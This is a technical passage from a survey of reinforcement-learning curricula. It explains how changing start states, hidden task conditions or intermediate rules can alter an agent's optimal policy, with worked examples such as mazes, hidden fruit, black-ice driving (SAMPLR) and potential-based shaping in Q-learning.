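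The identity holds only if every practice task occurs in the target, since otherwise it divides by zero. The original maze curriculum doesn't meet this condition, because the target has only one start and the practice squares lie elsewhere. When the tasks are starting states, the identity also gives different weights to the rewards of two episodes that pass through the same square from different starts. The rescaled reward therefore depends on where the episode began as well as on the current state.

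A positive factor cannot change which policy is best within a task, so a policy that is best in every task remains the best overall. But a factor of zero erases the task's reward and makes every policy equally good there, as happened at the south entrance.

The factors can change how suboptimal policies rank. Suppose 20% of episodes start at X and 80% at Y in the target mix, while 80% start at X and 20% at Y in the practice mix.

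| Policy | Return from X | Return from Y | Average on target mix | Average on practice mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Policy 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Optimal policy | 10 | 8 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

Policy 2 scores twice as high as policy 1 on the target mix but half as high on the practice mix. Policy 1 moves ahead once X makes up more than 40% of the starts. The optimal policy ranks first on both mixes, but its lead over policy 1 shrinks from 6.4 on the target mix to 1.6 on the practice mix.

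A potential-based bonus could not reorder the policies this way. With potentials of 5 at X and 1 at Y, the bonus subtracts 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 from every policy's average score on the target mix. The three scores become 0.2, 2.2 and 6.6, with the same order and gaps as before. This kind of shaping preserves how any two policies compare, while changing the starts preserves only the policy that is best everywhere.

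This is a serious weakness because training spends nearly all its time among suboptimal policies. Designers who stop during practice and keep the best policy so far could end up with policy 1. Kakade and Langford conclude that, in general, not every update can improve performance from both the practice starts and the real ones. They suggest mixing some real starts into the practice, which at least makes improvement on both possible.

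The identity also gives a way to undo the change. Multiplying each episode's contribution by μ(c)/p(c), which is 1/4 for X and 4 for Y, makes the average update match that of the target mix again. The updates become noisier, because the few episodes from Y then receive most of the total weight. The correction also removes the extra emphasis on X, which may have been the reason for the curriculum.

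### From good practice to good performance

Since training rarely reaches an exact optimum, designers need to know how much a small shortfall in practice can cost them on the target. The shortfall of π at a state, V*(s) − V^π(s), is never negative. Moving from one average of these shortfalls to another can therefore multiply the total by no more than the largest ratio between the weights:

target shortfall ≤ max μ(s)/p(s) × practice shortfall

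*Finding the Near Optimal Policy via Adaptive Reduced Regularization in MDPs* (2020) uses a conversion of this form. In the example with X and Y, the largest ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Policy 1 falls 1.6 short during practice, so it can fall at most 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 short on the target, and its actual shortfall equals this limit. In the maze with two entrances, starting 1% of practice runs at the south entrance instead of none lowers the ratio from infinity to 50.

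This bound is of limited use when the best possible practice score is unknown. Training usually stops when no further change seems to help much, which is weaker evidence. Kakade and Langford found a bound based on that evidence.

They first write the target shortfall as a sum of advantages along the optimal policy's route. Let d*(s) be the share of discounted time that π* spends in s when it starts from the target distribution. Then

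J(π*, μ) − J(π, μ) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average advantage of π*'s actions over π, with weights d*(s)

Suppose training has made the available advantages small, so that the best action in each state improves on π by only ε on average. This average is over the states that π visits in practice, while the shortfall depends on the states that π* visits on the target. Changing from one set of weights to the other costs at most the largest ratio between them. An agent that starts in s with probability p(s) also spends at least (1 − γ)p(s) of its discounted time there, which gives

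J(π*, μ) − J(π, μ) ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² × max d*(s)/p(s)

The last factor is the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. It compares the states where practice begins with the states an optimal agent visits at any point in an episode. Xiao notes that such a ratio is finite only if p gives some probability to every state with positive weight in the numerator, and that it is at most the number of states when p is uniform.

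In the maze with three corridors, an optimal agent at γ = 0.99 spends at most 1% of its discounted time on any square before the exit. If practice starts are spread evenly over the 41 squares other than the exit, the largest ratio is 0.01 × 41 = 0.41. The exit doesn't count because no action there could improve anything. The other factor, 1/(1 − γ)², is 10,000, so the shortfall is at most about 4,100ε. This bound is numerically weak, but it is finite and goes to zero with ε.

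If the agent practises only from the entrance, the coefficient is infinite, since every other square on the route has p(s) = 0. The bound then guarantees nothing, even though the practice and target starts are identical. An agent that always starts at the entrance can get stuck with a policy that rarely gets near the exit and that no small change will improve. A wide spread of starts makes it practise in the places where better actions would increase its reward. The mismatch coefficient is therefore a reason to use curricula as well as a limit on them.

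Agarwal and colleagues prove that in the narrow case the gradient, the slope that training follows, can nearly vanish while the policy is still far from optimal. Their example is a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, and policies that choose the correct one of four actions less than a quarter of the time. With H = 600, the gradient is below 10⁻⁷¹, yet the policy's return is at least 75 short of the best. This holds even for exact gradients, so too little data is not the cause.

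Coverage can also disappear during training. In Kakade and Langford's two-state example, the agent initially spends 20% of its time in the second state. As it learns to stay in the first, that share falls to about one in ten million, and learning in the second state nearly stops. They propose drawing starts from a more even distribution, ideally one that designers choose with some knowledge of which states good policies visit. A human demonstration supplies that knowledge. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) points out that a bounded coefficient requires a good set of starts but does not restrict the task itself. But Kakade and Langford's guarantee also requires a complete class of policies, as *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

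Agarwal and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent on a table of action preferences converges to the optimal value, V*, in every state, provided that training can start in every state and the steps are small enough. Under these conditions, changing how often training starts in each state doesn't change the values it reaches in the long run. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether convergence still holds when some states are never used as starting states, and they suspect that it can be exponentially slow in the number of states.

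Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study a mismatch that arises even when the start is not moved, in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*. In theory, an update from a state reached at step t should have weight γᵗ. Popular algorithms drop that factor and sample evenly from the collected experience, which gives too much weight to states late in an episode. Wang and colleagues prove that table-based policies still converge to the optimal return, again assuming that every non-final state has a positive chance of being a start.

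The wrong weights do affect the speed, sometimes for the better. When each state has a single best action, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t under both weightings, where t now counts updates. The ratio of the wrong weights' error to the correct weights' error is the average, over states, of the optimal agent's discounted share of time divided by its undiscounted share. If there are two states, and those shares are 95% and 5% with discounting and 90% and 10% without, the ratio is 0.78, so the wrong weights leave 22% less error. For more general policies such as neural networks, Wang and colleagues show only that training repeatedly comes near points where the true gradient is small, which need not be close to the optimum, and that it comes nearer to them as γ approaches 1.

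### Choosing the starts automatically

The theory favours starts that cover the optimal route, but during training nobody knows that route. Satici, Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Autonomous Curriculum Design via Relative Entropy Based Task Modifications*, look instead for states in which the agent acts unlike a competent one. Their measure is the relative entropy

Σ P_true(s, a) log[ P_true(s, a) / P_learnt(s, a) ]

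summed over the actions, where P_true holds a reference policy's action probabilities and P_learnt the agent's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the agent neglects actions that the reference favours. The method, READ-C, makes the visited state with the highest value the next starting point, and trains there until the value stops falling. The states, actions, transition rule and reward are the same throughout. After a set number of such steps, four in the main setup, the agent trains from the original start.

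One version of READ-C takes the reference probabilities from a teacher that has already learned the task, so it is of little use unless such a teacher already exists. The other version uses no teacher for the target task. It trains a separate model on a smaller version of the task to predict the relative entropy from signs such as how much the agent's policy has changed recently.

Satici and colleagues tested both versions on a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent had to fetch a key and open a lock without falling into a pit. Over 25 runs, the version without a teacher learned faster than training from the original start alone, and slightly faster than the version with a teacher. It also learned faster than a rival method that picks whichever task changes the policy most, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The overlap shrank notably when the comparison included the 245,000 training steps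 the rival method used to choose its tasks. Random starts near the goal did about as well as READ-C, though with a much longer curriculum.

Two newer methods use other signals. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) uses a robot's success rate on each part of the task to choose where its episodes begin. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) favours states that the current policy often visits and from which the outcome is still uncertain. On a 7-by-7 grid, this rule produced a reverse curriculum without any schedule, as the uncertain region moved back from the goal towards the start. If the agent always fails from a state, the outcome there is also certain, so such a rule gives the agent no practice from that state until some attempts succeed.

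Each of READ-C's early stages deliberately uses a single start or a small cluster of starts, so its coverage is poor. The final stage therefore has to rule out policies that do badly from the original start.

Satici and colleagues also offer a proof that their choice of starts doesn't affect convergence. Working backwards from the goal, they argue that if training converges from one state on a path, it converges from the state before it. They assume that the underlying learning method converges, and the proof concerns a type of learner that they used only in a separate parking task. Even where the proof applies, a network can converge without finding the best policy. In the key-and-lock grid, some runs never reached the highest reward, and the number that reached it depended on the method of choosing starts.

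## Hidden fruit and black ice: when a curriculum changes the optimal policy

The guarantee for moved starting points requires the agent to see everything that matters for its choice. Suppose an agent walks through several rooms and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. Only one is the right fruit, and the agent can't observe which. In 70% of episodes the right fruit is the apple, which then gives a reward of 3. In the other 30% it is the banana, which then gives a reward of 10. The wrong fruit gives no reward, and eating either one ends the episode.

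Ignoring discounting, an agent that always eats the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and one that always eats the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. Picking at random earns an average between the two. The optimal policy is to eat the banana, even though it is usually the wrong fruit.

Suppose a curriculum makes the apple right in 80% of practice episodes. Always eating the apple then earns 2.4 and always eating the banana earns 2.0, so the optimal policy in practice is to eat the apple. The reward for each fruit hasn't changed, and practice contains the same two kinds of episode as the target. But an agent that learns this policy will earn 2.1 on the real task, 30% less than the 3.0 it would earn by always eating the banana. If q is the share of episodes in which the apple is right, the two policies tie when 3q = 10(1 − q), or q = 10/13, about 77%. Raising the share from 70% to 75% therefore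 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while raising it to 78% changes it.

The task comes from *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), which calls the problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs in training and in testing. By the reweighting identity, showing the apple episodes 80% of the time is like giving a reward of 3.43 for a correct apple choice and 6.67 for a correct banana choice. A policy that was best in both kinds of episode would remain optimal after this change, but no policy can be best in both if it can't tell them apart.

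### When the history reveals the condition

Let θ be the hidden condition and τ the history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. From that point on, the expected return of a policy π is an average over the conditions that fit the history:

V(π|τ) = Σ P(θ|τ) · V(π|τ, θ), where P(θ|τ) is proportional to P(θ) · P(τ|θ)

The curriculum changes only one factor, P(θ), which is how often the condition occurs in training. The chance P(τ|θ) of seeing the history under a given condition and the return V(π|τ, θ) both depend on the rules of the task and the agent's actions.

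According to Jiang and colleagues, the shift is harmless if the history reveals the condition and the training and target distributions have the same support. If the history fits only one condition, P(θ|τ) is 1 for that condition, however rare or common it was in training. The shared support ensures that training includes the condition. A sign over the last door naming the right fruit would meet the first requirement, and the best policy would then be to eat the fruit it names, at both 70% and 80%. For the same reason, the problem does not arise in curricula over goals when the agent observes its goal.

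The history has to reveal the condition before the agent makes a choice that depends on it. Suppose the sign hangs in a side room, and the detour reduces the reward by 1. An agent that reads the sign always eats the right fruit, for an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 before subtracting the 1, compared with 3.0 without the sign, so the detour is worth taking. If the apple is right in 95% of practice episodes, reading the sign raises the average only from 2.85 to 3.35. The curriculum therefore makes skipping the sign the best policy, even though reading it would reveal the right fruit.

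Treating the whole history as the state lets the agent see its state again, but it doesn't restore the earlier theorem, because what follows a given history depends on P(θ). In the fruit task, the expected reward for eating the banana drops from 3 to 2 when the apple's share rises to 80%. So a curriculum over hidden conditions changes the expected rewards, and often the transition rule too, given what the agent has observed.

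### Leaving the fruit out of the curriculum

The actual fruit task was hard enough to need a curriculum. The agent had to cross up to eight rooms within 250 steps and kick open the locked doors between them, and each door could take several kicks. Kicking a wall by mistake reduced the agent's health, and enough mistakes killed it.

Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing levels, which are individual versions of the environment. Random sampling drew every level from the true distribution. The uncorrected curriculum, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), stored levels with high estimated regret and trained only on those. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. The third method, *naive grounding*, used the same curriculum to choose the rooms, but the simulator then redrew the correct fruit, with a 70% chance of the apple.

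Naive grounding requires designers to know how often each hidden condition occurs in reality, or to be able to sample from the real distribution. They must also be able to redraw the hidden part of a level without changing the rest. If the hidden part is related to a visible feature, they must draw it as often as it really occurs with that feature. For example, a curriculum that favours mountain roads should use the ice rate for mountain roads, not the average for all roads.

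In ten runs of 200 million steps per method, random sampling levelled off at a return of about 1.0 out of a possible 3.0. Its agents trained on the correct objective throughout but struggled to get through the rooms. The uncorrected curriculum did worst. Agents with naive grounding learned to eat the banana whenever they reached the end, and they solved levels with more rooms.

The uncorrected agents' best choice kept changing because the share of apple levels swung widely during training, whereas the example with a steady 80% suggests they would settle on the apple. An agent that always eats the banana has regret only on levels where the apple is right, so the curriculum favours those levels until the agent switches, and then it favours the others. The harm was smaller when Jiang and colleagues set the true share to 50% or 30%, farther from the 77% threshold, because the curriculum had to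 distort the mix more to reverse the best choice.

PLR also uses newly drawn levels only to estimate regret and doesn't train on them, so no stage of training has to follow the true mix of levels. It therefore lacks the every-stage guarantee, and it lacks the last-stage guarantee too unless designers add a final stage that follows the true mix.

### Ice that the driver cannot see

Naive grounding does little harm in the fruit task, where the hidden factor affects nothing until the last bite. It does more harm when the hidden factor shapes the whole episode and the agent needs practice with its rare values. Jiang and colleagues' second experiment used a simulated racing car on tracks with invisible black ice. The car can't accelerate or brake on an icy tile. Each track has its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of about 6%. Only about one track in 2,100 has an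 ice rate above 40%, so a driver that trains with naive grounding almost never encounters one.

Their second repair, *SAMPLR* (short for sample-matched PLR), lets the curriculum choose the ice but corrects what the agent learns from it:

1. The curriculum picks a track, however icy, and the agent drives on it.
2. At every step, a program works out how much ice a driver with this history should expect if the track came from the true distribution. After N₊ icy tiles and N₋ clean ones, the belief about the ice rate is Beta(1 + N₊, 15 + N₋). A driver that has met four icy tiles in ten should expect ice on 5/26 of the remaining ones, or 19%.
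3. A second simulator copies the exact physical state of the car and redraws the ice on all unvisited tiles according to that belief.
4. The agent's action is run in the second simulator, and training uses the reward and next state that result there. The original drive then continues on the original track.

The agent therefore gets more practice in situations that are rare in reality, but the consequences it learns from occur with realistic odds. If histories count as states, the curriculum now changes only how often each state comes up, not the transition rule or the expected rewards. As with moved starting points, one policy is then best everywhere. Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the corrected objective is also optimal under the true distribution after every history that training produces.

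SAMPLR requires a simulator that designers can set to any state, and it too needs the true distribution of the hidden factor. Designers can estimate that distribution from samples, but a biased estimate will bias the policy. They also need a way to compute or learn the belief in step 2, which was easy here because the Beta distribution has a simple updating rule. Training took 42 hours per run instead of 24. The proof also assumes the policy can use its whole history, but the driving network received only one image at a time.

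Random sampling is not automatically neutral either. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) points out that broadly randomising a simulator requires arbitrary assumptions about the distribution. If designers let the ice rate vary uniformly from 0 to 100%, a driver that has crossed ten clean tiles should expect ice on 8% of the rest, compared with 4% under Beta(1, 15). After a hundred clean tiles, both figures are close to 1%, because the driver has seen enough tiles to estimate the ice rate closely.

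All methods trained for 5 million steps. The test used Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than the practice tracks. The car earned 1,000 points for a full lap, divided among the track's tiles, and lost 0.1 points per step. The table gives mean returns over ten runs, with standard errors.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random sampling | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
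|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Under the true distribution, the uncorrected curriculum scored 75 points less than the same curriculum with naive grounding, a gap of more than three standard errors. It also scored less than random sampling, but that gap is too small to be sure of. SAMPLR and naive grounding did equally well under this distribution, so the extra practice on ice did not visibly hurt performance in ordinary conditions.

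SAMPLR's advantage appears on unusually icy tracks. Jiang and colleagues report p < 0.001 for its improvement at 40% and 60% ice, but the standard errors in the table suggest somewhat weaker evidence, since SAMPLR leads random sampling by about two and a half standard errors.

In Jiang and colleagues' opening illustration, a curriculum for a self-driving car favours difficult icy roads, and the car learns to drive slowly even in fair weather. In the experiment, the uncorrected curriculum instead gave the driver less ice than random sampling did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that clean tracks offer higher returns and so allow more regret. The lack of ice in training would also help explain why the uncorrected drivers did worst at every higher ice rate. Designers therefore can't assume that a curriculum designed to favour difficulty will err on the side of caution.

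*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports that training against an unrestrained adversary that controls other cars can also make a driving policy collapse into excessive caution. It attributes the collapse to the adversary removing the useful learning signal. This is a failure of training, which can happen without a change in the optimal policy.

### Weighting the episodes instead

Designers who can't reset a simulator mid-episode can instead let the curriculum choose the hidden condition and reweight the episodes, as with starting points. In the fruit task with 80% apples, the weights are 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for apple episodes and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for banana episodes. During practice, always eating the apple then scores 0.8 × 0.875 × 3 = 2.1, and always eating the banana scores 0.2 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.0. Both scores match those on the target.

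*Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments* (Arief, Timmerman and colleagues, 2024) tested such weights on simulated driving, where the hidden condition was how aggressive the other drivers were. Two sets of agents, one trained with the weights and one without, practised with aggressiveness spread evenly over a wide range. On an artificial target distribution in which very aggressive drivers were rare, the weights raised the success rate from 66% to 88% and cut collisions from 33% to 11%. With driver behaviour estimated from recordings of real traffic, the weights raised success from 75% to 85% at junctions but lowered it from 79% to 75% at roundabouts.

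The weights restore the objective in all three settings, so the roundabout result must come from learning or from chance. It is hard to tell which from the spreads that Arief and colleagues report, because several match the spread expected from single pass-or-fail episodes and provide little information about differences between training runs. SAMPLR changes the simulated consequences instead of using weights, so it avoids the noise that large weights add to the updates.

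### Levels that drop out of practice

None of these repairs works for a condition that never appears in training. Jiang and colleagues assume that the curriculum and the target have the same support, but Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) argue in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that a regret-seeking curriculum can violate this assumption by itself. The agent may be unable to eliminate its regret on levels with hidden answers, in which case the curriculum keeps returning to them and abandons levels where the agent could still improve.

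In one of their tests, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. On some levels it could see which lever was correct. On the others the answer was hidden and the stakes were ten times higher, with 10 for the correct lever and −10 for a wrong one. A random guess on a hidden level has an average regret of 19.7, whereas regret on a level with a visible answer cannot exceed 2. PLR trained almost entirely on the hidden levels, where agents can do no better than guess, and its agents then failed on the levels where the answer was visible.

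A modified curriculum began with ordinary training, then excluded levels that looked the same as those already used and practised on the rest. It solved all the visible levels and guessed as well as the original curriculum on the hidden ones. Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to produce the failure that this change corrects, and gave the curriculum exact regret values. They note that the failure had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could often do well on every level and partly because real methods only estimate regret.

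*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) generalises the point by splitting average regret on a mix of levels into a part that a better policy could remove and an irreducible part. In the fruit task at the true 70%, an agent that knew the right fruit would earn 5.1, while the best policy without that knowledge earns 3.0, so 2.1 of the regret is irreducible. Always eating the apple adds 0.9 of removable regret.

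### Newer work on shifted practice

Much of the other recent work concerns shifts in the training distribution more generally. Garcin and Guo (2023), in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, found that adaptively generating new levels can shift the training distribution so far that agents do worse on the target distribution. *DRED* (2024) therefore generates new levels that resemble a sample from the target distribution.

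*GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a robotics curriculum, takes a similar precaution by randomly mixing reference tasks from the target domain into training. Without them, success fell from 81.9% to 76.4% for a wheeled robot in narrow passages and from 79.2% to 74.1% for a four-legged one in confined spaces. These drops show that exposure to the target domain matters, but they don't isolate the effect of hidden conditions, because a lack of practice on relevant tasks could also cause them.

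*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) considers a trained policy that faces a new mix of hidden conditions. The policy behaves the same under each condition, so only the weights in its average performance change. If it was accurate under most conditions and the new mix consists mainly of those, it remains accurate. An agent that can gather evidence before committing may be accurate under most conditions, but no agent can be in the fruit task, because a policy that is always right about the apple is always wrong about the banana.

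Agents can also perform poorly under an adaptive curriculum for reasons unrelated to the optimal policy. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, trained agents with PLR on simulated physics tasks for two billion steps. In the most complex setting, PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agents were not learning to solve. Meanwhile, the agents' networks had deteriorated. Their parameters had grown, and their value estimates ranked outcomes less and less accurately. Limiting the size of the parameters substantially improved performance in that setting without changing the curriculum rule.

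This other explanation is a reason to be careful with the fruit and ice results. But the uncorrected curriculum and naive grounding use the same learning algorithm and curriculum method, and differ only in what controls the hidden factor. So the correction probably accounts for much of the gap, though it may also have made training steadier.

### Why potentials do not have this failure

Potential-based shaping doesn't change how often each hidden condition occurs, and the argument that its bonuses cancel applies to each run regardless of what the agent could see. Under any given hidden condition, shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, and the same is true on average over the true mix of conditions.

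Suppose the last room has a potential of 5 and everything else has 0. With no discounting, the agent gains 5 when it enters the room and loses 5 when it eats, whichever fruit it chooses, so the two policies still earn 2.1 and 3.0. Even a misleading potential of 4 on the square beside the apple has no lasting effect, because the agent loses the 4 whether it eats the apple or walks away. A potential that rises from room to room could guide the agent through the doors without affecting which fruit it should eat.

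Researchers have extended the method to partially observable problems, as *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes. The potential can also depend on the history instead of the current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a proof for this case, where the bonus is γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ) and hₜ is the list of states visited so far. The terms cancel as before.

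A potential that depends on the hidden condition can reveal it to the agent. Suppose the last room has a potential of 1 only when the apple is right. The bonuses still cancel, but an agent that receives its past rewards as an input could tell from the bonus on entering the room which fruit is right. It would then learn to rely on a clue that disappears when the shaping is removed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that when a potential depends on extra information, policy invariance holds only for an enlarged problem whose state or history includes that information. The optimal policies of the original task may therefore change.

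## Ending on the true task: table-based learners and a robot hand

Curricula over starting points or hidden conditions leave the rules of each episode unchanged, but many others change the rules in the early stages. Narvekar and colleagues give the example of Quick Chess, a series of small games that introduces children to chess. The first game has only pawns, on a five-by-five board. The second adds the king and a new objective, to keep the king alive.

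Curricula in robotics often start with easier physics. Randløv counted this as a form of shaping in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000). In *Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation with a Torque-Controlled Hand* (2022), Sievers, Pitz and Bäuml raised gravity gradually while an agent learned to turn a cube in a robot hand by touch alone, because full gravity, combined with a large filter constant, had hindered exploration. One of their test settings cut the cube's gravity by 95%, which makes a fall take about four and a half times as long. In typical runs, the agents learned to regrasp the cube after about a million steps. Their progress slowed when gravity began to rise, at around four million steps, and resumed when the curriculum ended at six million.

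An easier task can have a different optimal policy. Suppose the designers of the maze with three corridors remove the wall at the end of the dead end for the first stage. This changes the transition rule, but the reward for reaching the exit is still 1. The route through the dead end now reaches the exit in 11 steps and is worth 0.90 at γ = 0.99, while the short corridor is worth 0.86. The optimal policy is therefore to walk into the dead end, the same mistake that the distance bonus encouraged.

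This curriculum therefore lacks the every-stage guarantee, but it has the last-stage guarantee because the short corridor becomes optimal again once the wall is back.

Shaping that fades to zero has the same guarantee. Behboudian and colleagues proposed one such method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, for using arbitrary advice. The agent learns its action values Q from the true reward alone. It learns a second set of values, Φ, from the adviser's rewards with their sign reversed, and chooses the action with the largest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so after C episodes the agent acts on Q alone.

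On the two-by-two grid with the adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal, agents trained this way found the optimal policy. With good advice, they learned faster than agents without advice, both on a 20-by-20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. But Behboudian and colleagues chose the speed of fading to suit the advice, setting C to 50 for the good adviser and 5 for the bad one on the small grid. Designers who don't know how good their adviser is can't make that choice.

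If training stops while ξ is still large, the agent may still follow bad advice, just as an agent whose training stops before the wall returns will walk into the dead end. For these methods, the contrast between shaping and curricula disappears. Both end on the right objective but can teach the wrong behaviour first, so the outcome depends on whether the last stage can undo it.

### When the starting values stop mattering

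In a small task, the agent can keep a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. *Q-learning*, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, updates one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the expression in brackets is the error of the old estimate. When the last stage of a curriculum begins, the table contains whatever the earlier stages left there. By the standard convergence theorem, those contents cease to matter in the long run. The estimates converge to the true optimal values, Q*, from any starting table, under these conditions:

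- The task has finitely many states and actions, its rewards are bounded, and γ is below 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

The condition on the sum of the rates ensures that the old value fades. Each update multiplies its weight by 1 − α. With rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the old value has a weight of 1/(n + 1) after n updates, which goes to zero. With rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, half of the old value stays in the estimate forever. The condition on the squares makes random variation in the rewards and next states average out.

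Old estimates also enter an update through the value of the next state, but γ shrinks their influence. Suppose two copies of an agent start with tables that differ by at most 10 in any entry, and then experience the same moves. At γ = 0.99, their update targets differ by at most 9.9. Once both have updated every entry often enough, the largest gap between the tables is about 9.9 or less. After another such round it is about 9.8 or less, and it takes nearly 700 rounds to bring it down to 0.01.

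All of this must happen in the last stage, since updates on an easier task move entries toward different values. The learning rate also matters. If an entry has had 10,000 updates during practice at rates of 1/n, and the schedule continues, it takes another 990,000 updates for the weight of its inherited value to fall to 1%. If the schedule starts again at 1/2, it takes 99.

The maze shows how slow the correction can be. In the stage without the wall, the agent learns that moving from the end of the dead end into the exit is worth 1. When the wall returns, that move earns nothing and leaves the agent where it was. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, each push against the wall lowers the estimate by only 0.1%. Turning round and leaving by the short corridor is worth 0.79 from there, with the first move undiscounted. The agent would push about 240 times before turning back, even if the rest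 of the table were already correct.

If the designers had instead used the distance bonus of 0.1 a step and then switched it off, the estimate would have started at 10, and the agent would have needed about 2,500 pushes to recover. The agent eventually recovers in both cases, which differ only in the size of the error it starts with.

### Potential-based shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora showed that, for a table-based learner, potential-based shaping amounts to choosing the starting values. The proof compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives the bonus γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on each move. The other starts with the same table, but with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s, and receives no bonus.

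Suppose γ = 0.9, Φ(s) = 2 and Φ(s') = 4, the move earns no reward, and Q₀ is zero everywhere. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first update looks like this:

| | Agent with the bonus | Agent with the starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s, a) before the move | 0 | 2 |
| Best value in s' | 0 | 4 |
| Bonus | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 | none |
| Error | 1.6 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.6 | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 |
| Q(s, a) after the move | 0.8 | 2.8 |

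Both entries rise by 0.8, so they still differ by exactly 2, which is Φ(s).

The general proof is by induction. Let Δ(s, a) be the total change to an entry so far, and assume that it has been the same for both agents. The second agent's next error is

r + γ max[ Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + Δ(s', a') ] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Φ(s') is the same for every action in s', so it can come out of the maximum. This gives

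r + [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ max[ Q₀(s', a') + Δ(s', a') ] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

which is the first agent's error, bonus included. The next change is therefore also the same for both. Since Δ is zero everywhere at the start, the two agents make identical changes throughout training.

This assumes that both agents experience the same moves, but the way they choose actions gives no reason for their moves to differ. Within a state, the second agent's values are all higher by the same Φ(s), and most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between values. For example, an agent may always take the action with the highest value, or do so most of the time and otherwise move at random. Under such rules, both agents choose each action with the same probability.

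The result also covers Sarsa, a variant that uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Wiewiora concludes that designers who use a table should set the starting values and leave the reward unchanged. The proof requires a fixed potential, because designers can set the starting values only once.

### The table that a curriculum hands on

A curriculum also supplies starting values. Narvekar and colleagues describe a common way to carry knowledge between tasks, in which the agent starts the next task with the action values it learned in the previous one. These values influence which actions it tries first.

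An ordinary potential adds the same number to every action in a state, so it gives the agent no initial preference among them. At the entrance to the maze, an agent with such a potential and an otherwise empty table would initially choose at random. But a table from an earlier stage can rank the actions. After practice in the maze without the wall, it ranks the dead end above the short corridor, so the agent begins the last stage with a complete but wrong policy.

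Shaping can express such a ranking if the potential depends on the action as well as the state. Suppose Φ(s, a) is the inherited value of action a in state s. A learner that starts from these values is equivalent to one that starts from zero, receives a bonus of γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), and chooses the action with the largest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). In Q-learning, a' must be the action with the largest such sum in the next state, s'.

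The 2015 advice method skipped the step of adding Φ back to the shaped estimates. Suppose two actions have true values of 5 and 4 and potentials of 3 and 1. The shaped estimates settle at 2 and 3, which reverses the ranking of the actions, and adding the potentials restores 5 and 4. An agent that inherits the table doesn't need this correction, because the potentials are already part of its estimates.

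For a table-based learner, then, transferring action values from an earlier task is a form of potential-based shaping. Even if the inherited ranking of actions is entirely wrong, Q-learning will still converge to the optimal values under the conditions above.

### Why a bad start can last

The theorem puts no limit on how long learning takes, and the direction of an error in the starting values matters as much as its size. An agent goes where its estimates are too high and finds out that they are wrong, but it avoids places where they are too low, so it may not discover those errors for a very long time.

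Suppose the practice maze has a locked gate at the far end of the short corridor. The agent learns to leave by the 17-step corridor and to turn back from every square of the short one. The designers then open the gate for the last stage. An agent that makes a random move a tenth of the time will occasionally step into the short corridor, but each further step forward must also be random. Its chance of reaching the exit before its policy takes it back to the entrance is about one in 10²². Random moves would eventually get it through, so the theorem still applies, but no real training run would last that long.

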